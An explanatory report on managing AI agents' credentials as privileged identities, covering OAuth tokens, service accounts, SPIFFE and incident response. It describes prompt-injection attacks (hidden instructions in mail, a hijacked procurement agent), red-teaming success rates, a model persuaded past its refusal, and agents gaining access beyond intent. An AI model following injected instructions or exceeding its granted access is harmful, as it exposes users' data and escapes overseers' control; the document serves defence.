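# AI agents as privileged identities in security incident response

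## AI agents, their credentials and how a security team responds to an incident

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person approving each step. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that sends mail, queries a database or changes a cloud setting. The systems behind these tools restrict access, so the agent identifies itself with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens. If an attacker gains control of the agent, or the agent goes wrong on its own, those credentials largely determine how much damage can follow, and they determine what a security team has to switch off.

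Companies already control privileged identities more strictly than other accounts. A privileged identity is one whose permissions allow serious harm if misused, such as a system administrator's account. Standards bodies are still working out how AI agents fit into this scheme. In a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for outside views on what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to set minimal permissions for software whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

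### From an instruction to a credential

A company might have an agent that reads its support mailbox and opens tickets in a separate ticketing system. The support manager types an instruction to go through that morning's mail and open a ticket for each new fault. The application that runs the agent sends this instruction to the model with a list of the available tools, in this case one for reading mail and one for creating tickets. The list gives each tool's name, description and required input format.

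The model answers with a structured request that names the mail tool and fills in its inputs. That is all the model does at this stage. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the rule reads: "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code in the application picks up the request, fetches the mail and sends the text back to the model, which may then request a ticket with a certain title and description. The round trips continue until the model returns something other than a tool request, usually its final answer. (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic's own servers run the code.)

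The model supplies the ticket's title and description. The application's code then attaches a credential, such as a key or token, and sends the request over the network to the ticketing system. With tools that the developer writes, Claude receives only the tool's description and the result, so the developer can keep the credential hidden from the model. This prevents the model from leaking the credential in a reply, but it doesn't prevent harmful requests, because the code attaches the same valid credential to a harmful ticket as to a sensible one. Both risks are greater for an agent that can run shell commands, since a command may be able to read credentials on the same machine.

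Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server, and Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 of them, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for credentials. They are optional, but a server that adopts them for web traffic must require an access token with every request, check that the token is meant for that server, and not pass the token along.

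If an agent reaches the ticketing system through an MCP server, the connection from the server to the ticketing system needs a second credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, found that developers often relied on custom code for this second connection. An investigator tracing a single false ticket may need the logs from both connections.

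### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

When the request arrives, the ticketing system must establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). The caller is a principal, meaning any person, program or agent that a system can recognise and give permissions to. An agent that works for someone can involve two principals, the agent and the user, and South asks for a separate check on each. The first confirms that the software is the agent in question, and the second confirms that the user is genuine and meant to hand over these particular permissions.

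The Model Context Protocol prescribes different error codes for authentication and authorization failures. A missing, invalid or expired token gets code 401, which is officially labelled "Unauthorized" even though the failure is usually one of authentication. A valid token without enough permission gets 403. The server should then list the permissions that the operation needs, and an agent acting for a user should request a new token that covers those as well as everything it requested before. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a job, and a review from the day of installation may not reflect what the agent holds now.

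### Tokens and scopes

Most of this vocabulary comes from OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problem OAuth addresses. An application that needed a user's data used to ask for the user's password and store it. The application then had access to everything the password protected, and the user could only cut it off by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth instead gives the application a separate credential.

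In the support example, the agent sends the manager's browser to an authorization server that the mail service trusts. The manager logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never handles the password. The browser carries a code back to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token, a usually short-lived credential that a program presents with each request. The mail service checks the token and returns the mail. OAuth also covers a program that acts for itself, which proves its own identity to the authorization server and gets a token with no user involved.

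Many access tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that a program can present a bearer token without any further proof that it is entitled to use it. Anyone who steals the token can therefore use it too. A short lifetime limits the harm, and the token in the paper's worked example is valid for one minute.

Because access tokens expire, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mail service. The refresh token is more valuable to an attacker than the access token, and waiting for the access token to expire may not shut out an attacker who holds the refresh token.

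A scope limits what the holder of a grant or token may do with it. The support agent might hold one scope for reading mail and another for creating tickets. A scope restricts kinds of action but doesn't check whether a particular action is warranted, so a token that allows ticket creation also allows the agent to create large numbers of false tickets.

### Four identities for one agent

The same support agent can appear to the ticketing system in several ways.

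- A service account is an account that belongs to a program, not a person, and carries its own permissions. The agent signs in under a name such as "support-agent", and that name appears as the author of each ticket.
- A delegated OAuth grant is a user's recorded permission for an application to use part of that user's access. The manager approves reading mail and creating tickets, and the agent receives tokens for those two things only.
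- Impersonation means acting so that the receiving system sees only the user and not the agent. A ticket from the agent carries the manager's name, exactly as if the manager had typed it.
- A shared token is one credential that several agents, programs or people use. The support agent, a nightly reporting script and two engineers all present the same key, and the ticketing system has no way to distinguish them.

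These can overlap in practice, since a shared token is often the key to a service account. Delegation and impersonation are also more alike than they seem. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, in which the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the party it acts for. A delegated token can identify both parties, but the standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue one that does.

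### Prompt injection

An attacker can misuse these credentials without stealing them through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a stranger could send the support address a plausible fault report that includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction to copy the last fifty customer messages into a ticket the stranger can see. If the agent complied, it would use its own valid credentials to copy the messages.

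David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the weakness persists. SQL injection is an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through, for example, a web form. Programmers can stop it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the manager's instruction and the stranger's mail. Training and careful marking of outside content make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that the weakness will ever be completely fixed. He advises assuming that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

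One remedy in the same post is to reduce the agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would severely limit what the support agent can do, since strangers write nearly all of its mail.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes the case of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents.

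### The phases of incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on responding to incidents. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. This definition doesn't require a stolen password, so it covers an agent that leaks customer mail after following a stranger's hidden instruction, even if every login was valid.

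The 2012 edition of the guidance described incident response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed the next round of preparation. Incidents were fairly rare at the time, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The April 2025 revision therefore organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, from detection and analysis through containment, eradication and recovery. The review is now part of Identify, and teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to finish.

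Detection means finding possible attacks among many logged events. Software filters the events down to a number that people can read, and the team declares an incident when what it sees meets criteria it set beforehand. For the support agent, the first sign might be a burst of tickets at three in the morning, or a run of failed tool calls as an attacker tries different wordings.

During analysis, investigators establish what happened and in what order, which systems were involved, and what the root cause was. They preserve the logs and record their own actions. They also estimate how far the incident has spread, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue on other systems indefinitely. When an agent is involved, investigators must also work out whether the principal in the log was the agent, a person, or one acting under the other's name.

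Containment stops the incident from expanding. Responders might quarantine malware or isolate a laptop, and for an agent they would cut off its credentials. The measure may be an emergency workaround for a few hours or a permanent change. Some teams delay containment and steer the attacker into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to gather evidence. The guidance warns that this is dangerous because the attacker may use the time to reach other systems, and it tells teams to consult their lawyers first. It also says a company's policy should state in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down technology. For the support agent, someone with that authority has to be available overnight.

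Eradication removes the attacker's means of access, such as malware, breached accounts and exploited vulnerabilities. In the support case, the malicious email counts as one of these because the agent may well read it again. Recovery returns systems to normal operation by restoring clean backups, changing passwords and tightening controls where the incident exposed a gap. It ends with a check that everything works.

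### Privileged access before agents

Companies had long managed human administrators' access through a set of controls called privileged access management. They kept the passwords and keys to their most powerful accounts in a vault, an encrypted store that released them only to people whose identity it had checked. An administrator took out a password for a particular job, often after providing a second login factor and a reason. The vault changed the password afterwards, so any copy soon stopped working. Some vaults opened the connection themselves and never showed the administrator the password.

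Administrators worked from ordinary accounts and requested elevated rights only when they needed them, such as for an hour to patch a server, sometimes with a colleague's approval. The rights expired when the time was up. Anyone who stole an administrator's everyday password therefore got only the ordinary account. Security teams now call this just-in-time access. It reduces the blast radius, which is everything an attacker or a faulty agent could read, change or disrupt before the team contains the compromise.

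During the elevated session, a gateway between the administrator and the server recorded the commands or the screen. Each privileged account also had a named owner, who could explain its purpose and confirmed at each review that it should still exist. Having an owner mattered most for built-in accounts, such as "root" on a Linux server, which otherwise belong to nobody. Many companies applied these controls unevenly and often had forgotten accounts and shared passwords.

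These controls were designed for a person who could type a reason, wait ten minutes for approval and answer for what was recorded afterwards. ASD's ACSC cautions that governance for human actors does not always work for autonomous agents. Approval is the clearest example. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as the number of agents grows, and to start approving them by reflex.

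## Should an AI agent that can act count as a privileged identity?

The argument for treating an agent as a privileged identity has four steps:

1. An identity is privileged if its misuse can cause serious harm.
2. An agent's effective permissions are those of all its tools combined, which can exceed what any single integration suggests.
3. The agent chooses its actions at run time, and what it reads can steer the choice.
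4. An agent that can act therefore needs at least the controls that a company applies to a human administrator.

By this definition, whether an identity is privileged depends on how much harm its permissions allow, regardless of whether a person, a script or an AI model uses it. An agent that can only look up the weather has almost nothing to misuse, so it doesn't count as privileged. Agents are harder to classify when they seem harmless or seem to fit a category companies already know how to manage.

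### Is a read-only agent harmless?

Exempting a read-only agent from privileged status is risky because the agent can disclose what it reads simply by replying to the wrong person, even though it can't delete a database or approve a payment. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking.

A demonstration in Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) shows why even read access needs limits. Okta, which sells identity products, ran the demonstration in its own lab. A security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server. The agent had no standing credentials, so Okta's software issued a certificate for that session alone, and the agent was on the server 37 seconds after the analyst began. Its first command found a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and runs the commands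 it receives.

The agent had read-only access throughout. In Okta's tests, the model reliably refused to read the file where Linux stores scrambled passwords. The testers then asked it to analyze a map of a running program's memory, a plausible request in an investigation, and after a few attempts the model agreed. The server's operating system still blocked the command, because its rule didn't depend on the model's judgment.

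Agents with read-only access also tend to gain write access over time. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up. When they later want the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add write access without redesigning the role, and nobody reviews it afterward.

The objection holds for an agent that reads only what the company would be willing to publish. For any other agent, a reviewer has to check both what it can read and where its output can go.

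### Combined permissions and the confused deputy

Reviewing an agent's tools one at a time misses what it can do by combining them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can combine information from all four and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. The support agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one administrator approved reading the mailbox and another approved creating tickets. The agent could then copy customers' mail into tickets, exposing it to everyone who can view them, even though neither administrator approved that.

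In their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace the difficulty to how people instruct agents. If a user asks for a report based on certain records, the agent can process the records itself or send them to an outside service. The user gets the report either way, but the second method also gives the outside service the records. The user approved a goal, and permission to reach it one way does not necessarily cover another. Booth and colleagues list a related problem among their open questions, which is how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined and whether the user who asked may see the result.

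Many agents have permissions of their own, and people can use such an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. An agent misused in this way is a confused deputy, a program with high permissions that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. An agent that holds only some of one user's permissions can fairly be described as that user's tool, because the two together can't do more than the user could do by hand, and the company already controls the user.

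The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies explains the pattern with an invented case. An organization sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends it carefully worded requests through that tool. The agent changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

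In such a case the attacker doesn't need a password for the financial system. That system checks whether the procurement agent may approve payments, which it may, but cannot identify who prompted the request. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. If the organization had rated each tool separately, it would have rated the compromised one low-risk, although an attacker could reach the payment system through it.

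Even an agent with no more than its user's permissions differs from an ordinary tool such as a mail program. The user sets the goal but the agent picks the steps, so the user may learn of a step only afterwards. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent running under a user's local account may act without that user's full understanding or consent. Okta responds by treating the person and the agent as a pair and recording both. This accounts for the valid part of the objection, which is that the analyst who gave the order bears some responsibility for what follows.

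### How often attackers can steer an agent

An agent's freedom to choose its own steps would matter much less if attackers almost never managed to redirect it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed in a public competition. The 464 participants attacked 13 leading models from 2025 in 41 scenarios, 37 of which counted towards the reported rates.

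In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as checking a user's mail for anything urgent. The participant wrote part of something the agent would read next, such as a marketing email. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking the notice of a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of the action. Software usually checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

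Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-calling agents like the support agent, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% against coding agents.

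A leaked mailbox is a security incident whether or not the agent mentions the leak, but these rates exclude harmful actions when the agent's reply failed the remaining conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its replies met those conditions only about half the time.

In other respects the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to a support address would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for a single agent turn and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. That bound may be a little too low, since the average includes beginners' failures and an expert with the same inside knowledge would presumably do better. The organizers also switched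 off extended reasoning in most of the models, and developers have since released stronger models.

Attackers can also try again. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace against every model. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 messages would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a mail filter might catch that many messages, but a low success rate per attempt is still limited protection for an agent that reads strangers' mail all day.

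Tests with known attacks can badly understate the risk. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment on a Claude model from 2024. The strongest earlier attack worked 11% of the time, while the best attack that testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. These figures can't be used to estimate the risk for current agents, but they show why the later measurement relied on people who could adapt their attacks.

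The choice of model affects how easily an agent can be hijacked, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that resistance did not consistently rise with a model's general ability. A company therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack. Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model.

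An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. NIST warns that an agent pursuing an ordinary goal may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more access. A reviewer who assumes that the agent will pursue its goal only in the way its designers intended will underestimate both risks.

### Is an agent just another service account?

Many agents already run under service accounts, and companies have rules for changing those accounts' credentials regularly, keeping their permissions narrow, and switching them off when something goes wrong. On this view, agents don't need a separate category.

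Okta gives three reasons why service accounts are a poor fit for AI agents. An agent often acts for a particular person, but a service account doesn't record who that person is. The text an agent reads can change what it does, whereas a conventional program follows its code. And each additional agent that uses the same stored key increases the harm a single leaked file can cause.

The last point is weaker than the other two, because ordinary programs that share a key have the same problem. Any program that serves many people through one account can also lose the user's identity. Agents differ from these programs because text can redirect them. Reviewers can read a nightly backup job's code and know roughly what it will do, but they can't predict an agent's actions this way when it works out its plan from that morning's mail.

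*Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise*, a practitioner's blog post, argues that an agent is still a service account, though one that can improvise. An agent uses the same keys, grants and cloud roles as any other program, and platform teams already know how to issue, restrict and revoke them. Those controls are still necessary, but they are incomplete because they depend on someone having described the job in advance. The post concludes that AI "makes sloppy IAM [identity and access management] more expensive".

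Okta and its critic disagree less than their titles suggest. Okta also says that existing tools for privileged access, such as session recording and just-in-time access, matter more for agents, and that only the identity model has to change. NIST likewise finds that most problems with early agents come from old mistakes, such as shared credentials, keys that never expire and overly broad roles.

Okta's buying advice is the more questionable part of its case. Okta argues that one platform should handle both the login and the privileged access, because with two vendors the user's identity can get lost or garbled between products and investigators would have to join two sets of logs. Both drawbacks are plausible, but Okta sells such a platform, and its post demonstrates only Okta's own products. In the demonstration, the token that named both the analyst and the agent came from OAuth token exchange,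 an open standard that other companies can also use.

### Misuse of properly granted permissions

The strongest objection to the argument is that strict identity controls may achieve little even if agents are privileged. Proving an agent's identity won't stop it from taking a permitted action at the wrong moment.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a company whose agent for installing security patches has broad write access to the file system. An insider asks the agent to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks.

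Most of the controls for human administrators would not have stopped the agent from deleting the logs. Even with its own identity, a named owner and permissions that expired when the patching job ended, it would still have deleted them during the job. A recording of the session would have helped investigators afterwards. Recording also deters misuse by human administrators, who could lose their jobs over it, but it can't be relied on to deter an agent.

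A narrower permission would have worked, since installing patches doesn't require write access to firewall logs. A check on the action itself would also have worked, such as the six agencies' advice to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Zhou and Zhang list four families of control for agents: identity and delegation, writing the policy for a task, checking each action against that policy, and restricting where data may go once the agent has read it. In the support case, restricting where data may go could keep customers' messages out of a ticket that outsiders can see, even though the agent may read mail and create tickets.

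Human approval is the control most likely to weaken with use, given South's prediction that people will approve requests reflexively. NIST compares the problem to an existing attack in which criminals send a user repeated login prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* suggests letting the agent investigate freely but requiring a person's approval for sensitive changes and whenever a task crosses from one trusted area into another. Approving everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent hasn't yet planned its actions.

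The objection therefore shows that identity controls aren't enough, but it doesn't show that a company can do without them. They limit what a hijacked agent can reach and give responders something specific to switch off. The words "at least" in the fourth step are essential because an agent needs checks on its individual actions that many companies never imposed on their administrators.

### The duties that follow

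A company that accepts the argument should give the agent a distinct identity, name an owner, write down the agent's purpose, grant high permissions only for the task at hand, and test a way to stop the agent. The Five Eyes agencies and Microsoft recommend most of this in different words. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST imposes no duties and mostly asks questions.

| Duty | ASD's ACSC | Microsoft | Booth and colleagues |
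|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Separate keys or certificates for each agent, and a registry that shuts out unlisted agents | A dedicated identity, with no shared secret or reused service account | Open question: which details should identify an agent, and should they change with the task? |
| Named owner | Policies that settle who owns the risk and who answers for errors | A named owner for approvals and incident response | Open question: how to tie an agent's identity to a person's |
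| Written purpose | Clear, limited objectives with explicit prohibitions | A statement of what the agent may do and why | Open question: how an agent might convey what it intends |
| Just-in-time access | Required for high-impact or privileged actions | A minimal standing role, with extra permissions that end with the workflow | Open question: can permissions change as the agent's situation changes? |
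| Tested way to stop | Tested procedures for detection, containment and recovery | A rehearsed shutdown that invalidates credentials and tokens | Open question: how to manage and revoke an agent's keys |

A distinct identity lets responders cut off one agent without stopping other programs, and it lets investigators separate the agent's actions from a person's. Microsoft would keep this identity stable and make only the extra permissions temporary. The Five Eyes agencies want a cryptographic check of the agent's identity before every privileged call.

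An agent needs an owner partly because a team can't shut it down overnight without knowing it exists. *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* cites an April 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of these, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in their company during the past year, although 68% said they were highly confident that they could see which agents were there. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent. Token Security, a security vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

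An agent's stated purpose has to be specific enough for a reviewer to notice when the agent departs from it. "AI automation" is too vague, but a reviewer who read "Open a ticket for each new fault in the support mailbox" would want to know why the agent could also export customer records. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially, which would cover a read-only agent that later gains write access.

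Just-in-time access shortens the period in which a hijacked agent can do serious damage. It helps less if malicious text arrives during the task, when the agent has its extra permissions, so those permissions must also be narrow. Microsoft suggests separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes, and further approval for deletions, exports and changes to permissions.

To test the stopping procedure, someone should disable the agent's identity and confirm that its next call fails without the agent's cooperation. Microsoft also wants teams to rehearse undoing the agent's work, such as removing a mass of unwanted tickets it has created. The full sequence of shutdown steps depends on the kind of credential the agent holds.

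### The state of NIST's project

NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the program for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk Galluzzo (2026) was due to give on November 10. The talk's description still calls the project "planned". NIST intends to produce a practice guide with example systems that it would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

In mid-November 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) still listed the status of its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that now replaces "AI" on the project page.) The center has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback continuously. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*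 (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, is the second post in the project's series.

On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes industry responses to a separate NIST request for information about securing agents. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others favored unique credentials for each agent, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents considered NIST's existing digital identity guidelines the foundation, but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell security or identity services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same advice from six government agencies.

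### Should agents hold privilege at all?

The Five Eyes agencies advise organizations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. A company that followed this advice strictly would have no privileged agents to manage, yet in the same guidance the agencies explain how to issue credentials for an agent's privileged actions and when a person must approve high-impact ones.

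The agencies seem to expect many organizations to go further than they advise. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access in phases, because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. If this reading is right, a company that finds an agent is privileged should first ask whether it can remove the permissions that make it so, then apply the five duties to any that remain.

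An agent without permission to change anything important often can't do the job it was bought to do. The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a task can look low-risk until someone considers all the agent's tools together. The support agent only reads mail and opens tickets, but the mail may contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the agent probably already fails the "non-sensitive" condition.

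The sources conflict most clearly over security work. Booth and colleagues say their project might cover agents that analyze security information and recommend or take action on it, and they note the elevated risk that comes with such sensitive data. Okta presents its investigation of a server as a model for others to follow, but by the Five Eyes standard, a company should not yet give that job to an agent.

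## Service accounts: the agent acts under its own name

A service account, which belongs to the agent and has its own permissions, is the most direct way to give an agent a distinct identity. It works even when no user is logged in, so a support agent can open a ticket overnight.

Developers often call this application-only access because the token identifies only the application. A person may still have started the work. The support manager might tell the agent to go through the morning's mail, but the ticketing system receives neither the manager's name nor rights.

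### From registration to the permission check

An administrator first registers the agent with the company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins. In Microsoft's Entra ID, a registration includes a display name, a unique ID, credentials and a list of permissions, according to slides from SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. The administrator approves the permissions in advance, so no user has to approve them when the agent runs.

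One registered application can serve many companies. Each company has its own area of Microsoft's cloud, called a tenant, and the application gets a local account, called a service principal, in every tenant that uses it. Sophos explains that a credential can belong to the application or to a service principal, and that anyone who obtains a service principal's credential can sign in to the tenant with that account's permissions.

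When the agent runs, it has to prove its identity to the authorization server. The simplest proof is a client secret, a long random password that the agent sends to the server. An agent with a certificate instead uses a private key to sign a short statement, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. The private key never crosses the network, though an attacker can still copy it from a badly protected file. With workload identity, the platform that runs the agent confirms the agent's identity, so the agent needs no stored secret.

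The server then issues an access token, which often lasts about an hour. The OAuth standard advises against adding a refresh token here, because the agent can prove its identity again. A thief who has only the access token therefore loses access when it expires, but one who has the client secret can keep requesting new tokens until the secret expires or someone removes it.

The agent presents the token to the ticketing system, which checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for that system. The ticketing system then checks whether the account's roles (named sets of permissions) allow the requested operation.

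### Workload identity and the SPIFFE model

Developers often leak secrets by leaving them in code. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that public GitHub repositories contained more than half a million working credentials. Developers had exposed roughly 200,000 of them after GitHub turned on a default check meant to block such uploads.

Leaked secrets also tend to stay valid. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitGuardian retested valid secrets it had found in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that the company had also found 474 leaked keys for GitHub apps that still worked, some with administrator access. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so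 it profits from concern about leaks, but whether a key still works is easy to test. The figures cover software of all kinds, not just AI agents.

Workload identity removes the stored secret. A workload is a running process, container or service. The best-known open standard for identifying workloads is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the support agent, SPIRE would work as follows:

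1. An administrator registers a name, such as spiffe://example.com/support-agent, and lists the properties that a process must have to receive it.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the agent's machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The agent's process asks the helper for an identity without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which user account and program file the process is running from, or which container image.
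4. If the answers match the registration, the process receives a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). This is a certificate or signed token that contains the registered name and an expiry time.
5. The process presents the SVID to other services, and the helper renews it before it expires.

By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, so an attacker who finds an old certificate in a backup cannot use it. Even a current certificate is useless without its private key, which SPIRE normally keeps in the machine's memory. The tokens give less protection because they are bearer tokens. A thief can replay one until it expires, but only to the services listed in it. In either case, an attacker who wants lasting access must keep control of the machine or find another credential.

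Many outside services accept only an ordinary key. An agent can use its SVID to get that key from a vault when needed. HashiCorp's Vault added built-in support for SPIFFE in version 1.21, according to *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

The survey rates SPIFFE and related work as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but notes that an SVID proves which process is making a request without guaranteeing what that process will do next. If a stranger's email hijacks the support agent, the agent is still running from the registered program, so SPIRE keeps renewing its identity.

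### The agent's roles set the limit

Suppose a temporary worker on the support team can open only the tickets assigned to them, but can also chat with the agent. The worker asks it to summarize every complaint about one product. The agent reads the whole mailbox and answers, so the worker learns the contents of messages they aren't allowed to open. The mail service correctly granted access, since the agent's account is allowed to read the mailbox. The agent has acted as a confused deputy, although nobody attacked it and its instructions contained nothing malicious.

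The agent's developer could add a check on the user's rights before the agent replies. This helps, but the limit depends on the developer's code, and the mail service can't verify it. Microsoft says every service an agent calls should re-check roles and scope on each request. With a service account, the mail service can check only the agent's roles and scope, because the request doesn't identify the user.

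The account's roles also limit what senior people can do through the agent. If the finance director asked the support agent for payroll records, the payroll system would deny the request because the agent has no role there. It would also deny the request if the agent had been hijacked, regardless of who had been using it.

Built-in permissions are often broader than the agent needs. The support agent needs to read only one mailbox, but in Microsoft 365, an application with permission to read mail can read every mailbox in the tenant unless an administrator restricts it.

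### How roles grow

An agent's access can be appropriate at first and become too broad later, as in Microsoft's example of an agent that started with a "Reader" role and then gained write access. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the Reader role lets an agent view the resources it covers but not change them, while the built-in Contributor role lets it change or delete nearly all of them. An administrator who wants the agent to restart one stuck server might assign Contributor across a whole subscription, which can contain hundreds of resources. The agent could then delete the company's databases. A list of the company's agents wouldn't show the change, because the agent's name, owner and credential would all stay the same.

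Microsoft recommends building roles around the smallest useful piece of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and limiting each role by resource, data type and operation. The support agent's role might cover one mailbox, exclude messages marked confidential, and allow reading but not exporting. Microsoft also recommends regular reviews to remove permissions the agent no longer needs.

Reviews are difficult at the scale of a large company. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. An expiry date on extra permissions is probably more dependable, because the permissions end even if nobody reviews them.

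### Default permissions on Google's Vertex AI

An agent can also have too much access from the moment it starts. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI agents. *Double Agents*, the team's report, explains that an agent on the platform ran by default under a service account that Google managed. Google called this account a "per-project, per-product" service agent, which suggests that several AI agents in one project would have shared it.

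The researchers built and deployed an agent with a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool contacted the metadata service, an internal address where programs on Google's cloud get their credentials, and returned the service account's access token. With that token, the researchers could read all the data in every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project, whatever the agent's intended job.

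The same token let them download restricted software images from Google's repositories, which ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. They also found deployment files that named another restricted Google bucket, but they lacked permission to open it. Google confirmed that its controls prevented the service account from altering the production images, so an attacker could not have used the account to plant malicious code in them.

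The token's default scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. Google also requires the account itself to have permission, and by default this one had none for those services. The broad scopes therefore did no immediate harm, but they left the account's permissions as the only check protecting the company's mail and documents.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own and give it only the permissions the agent needs. This is sound advice, but it helps only customers who know about the problem.

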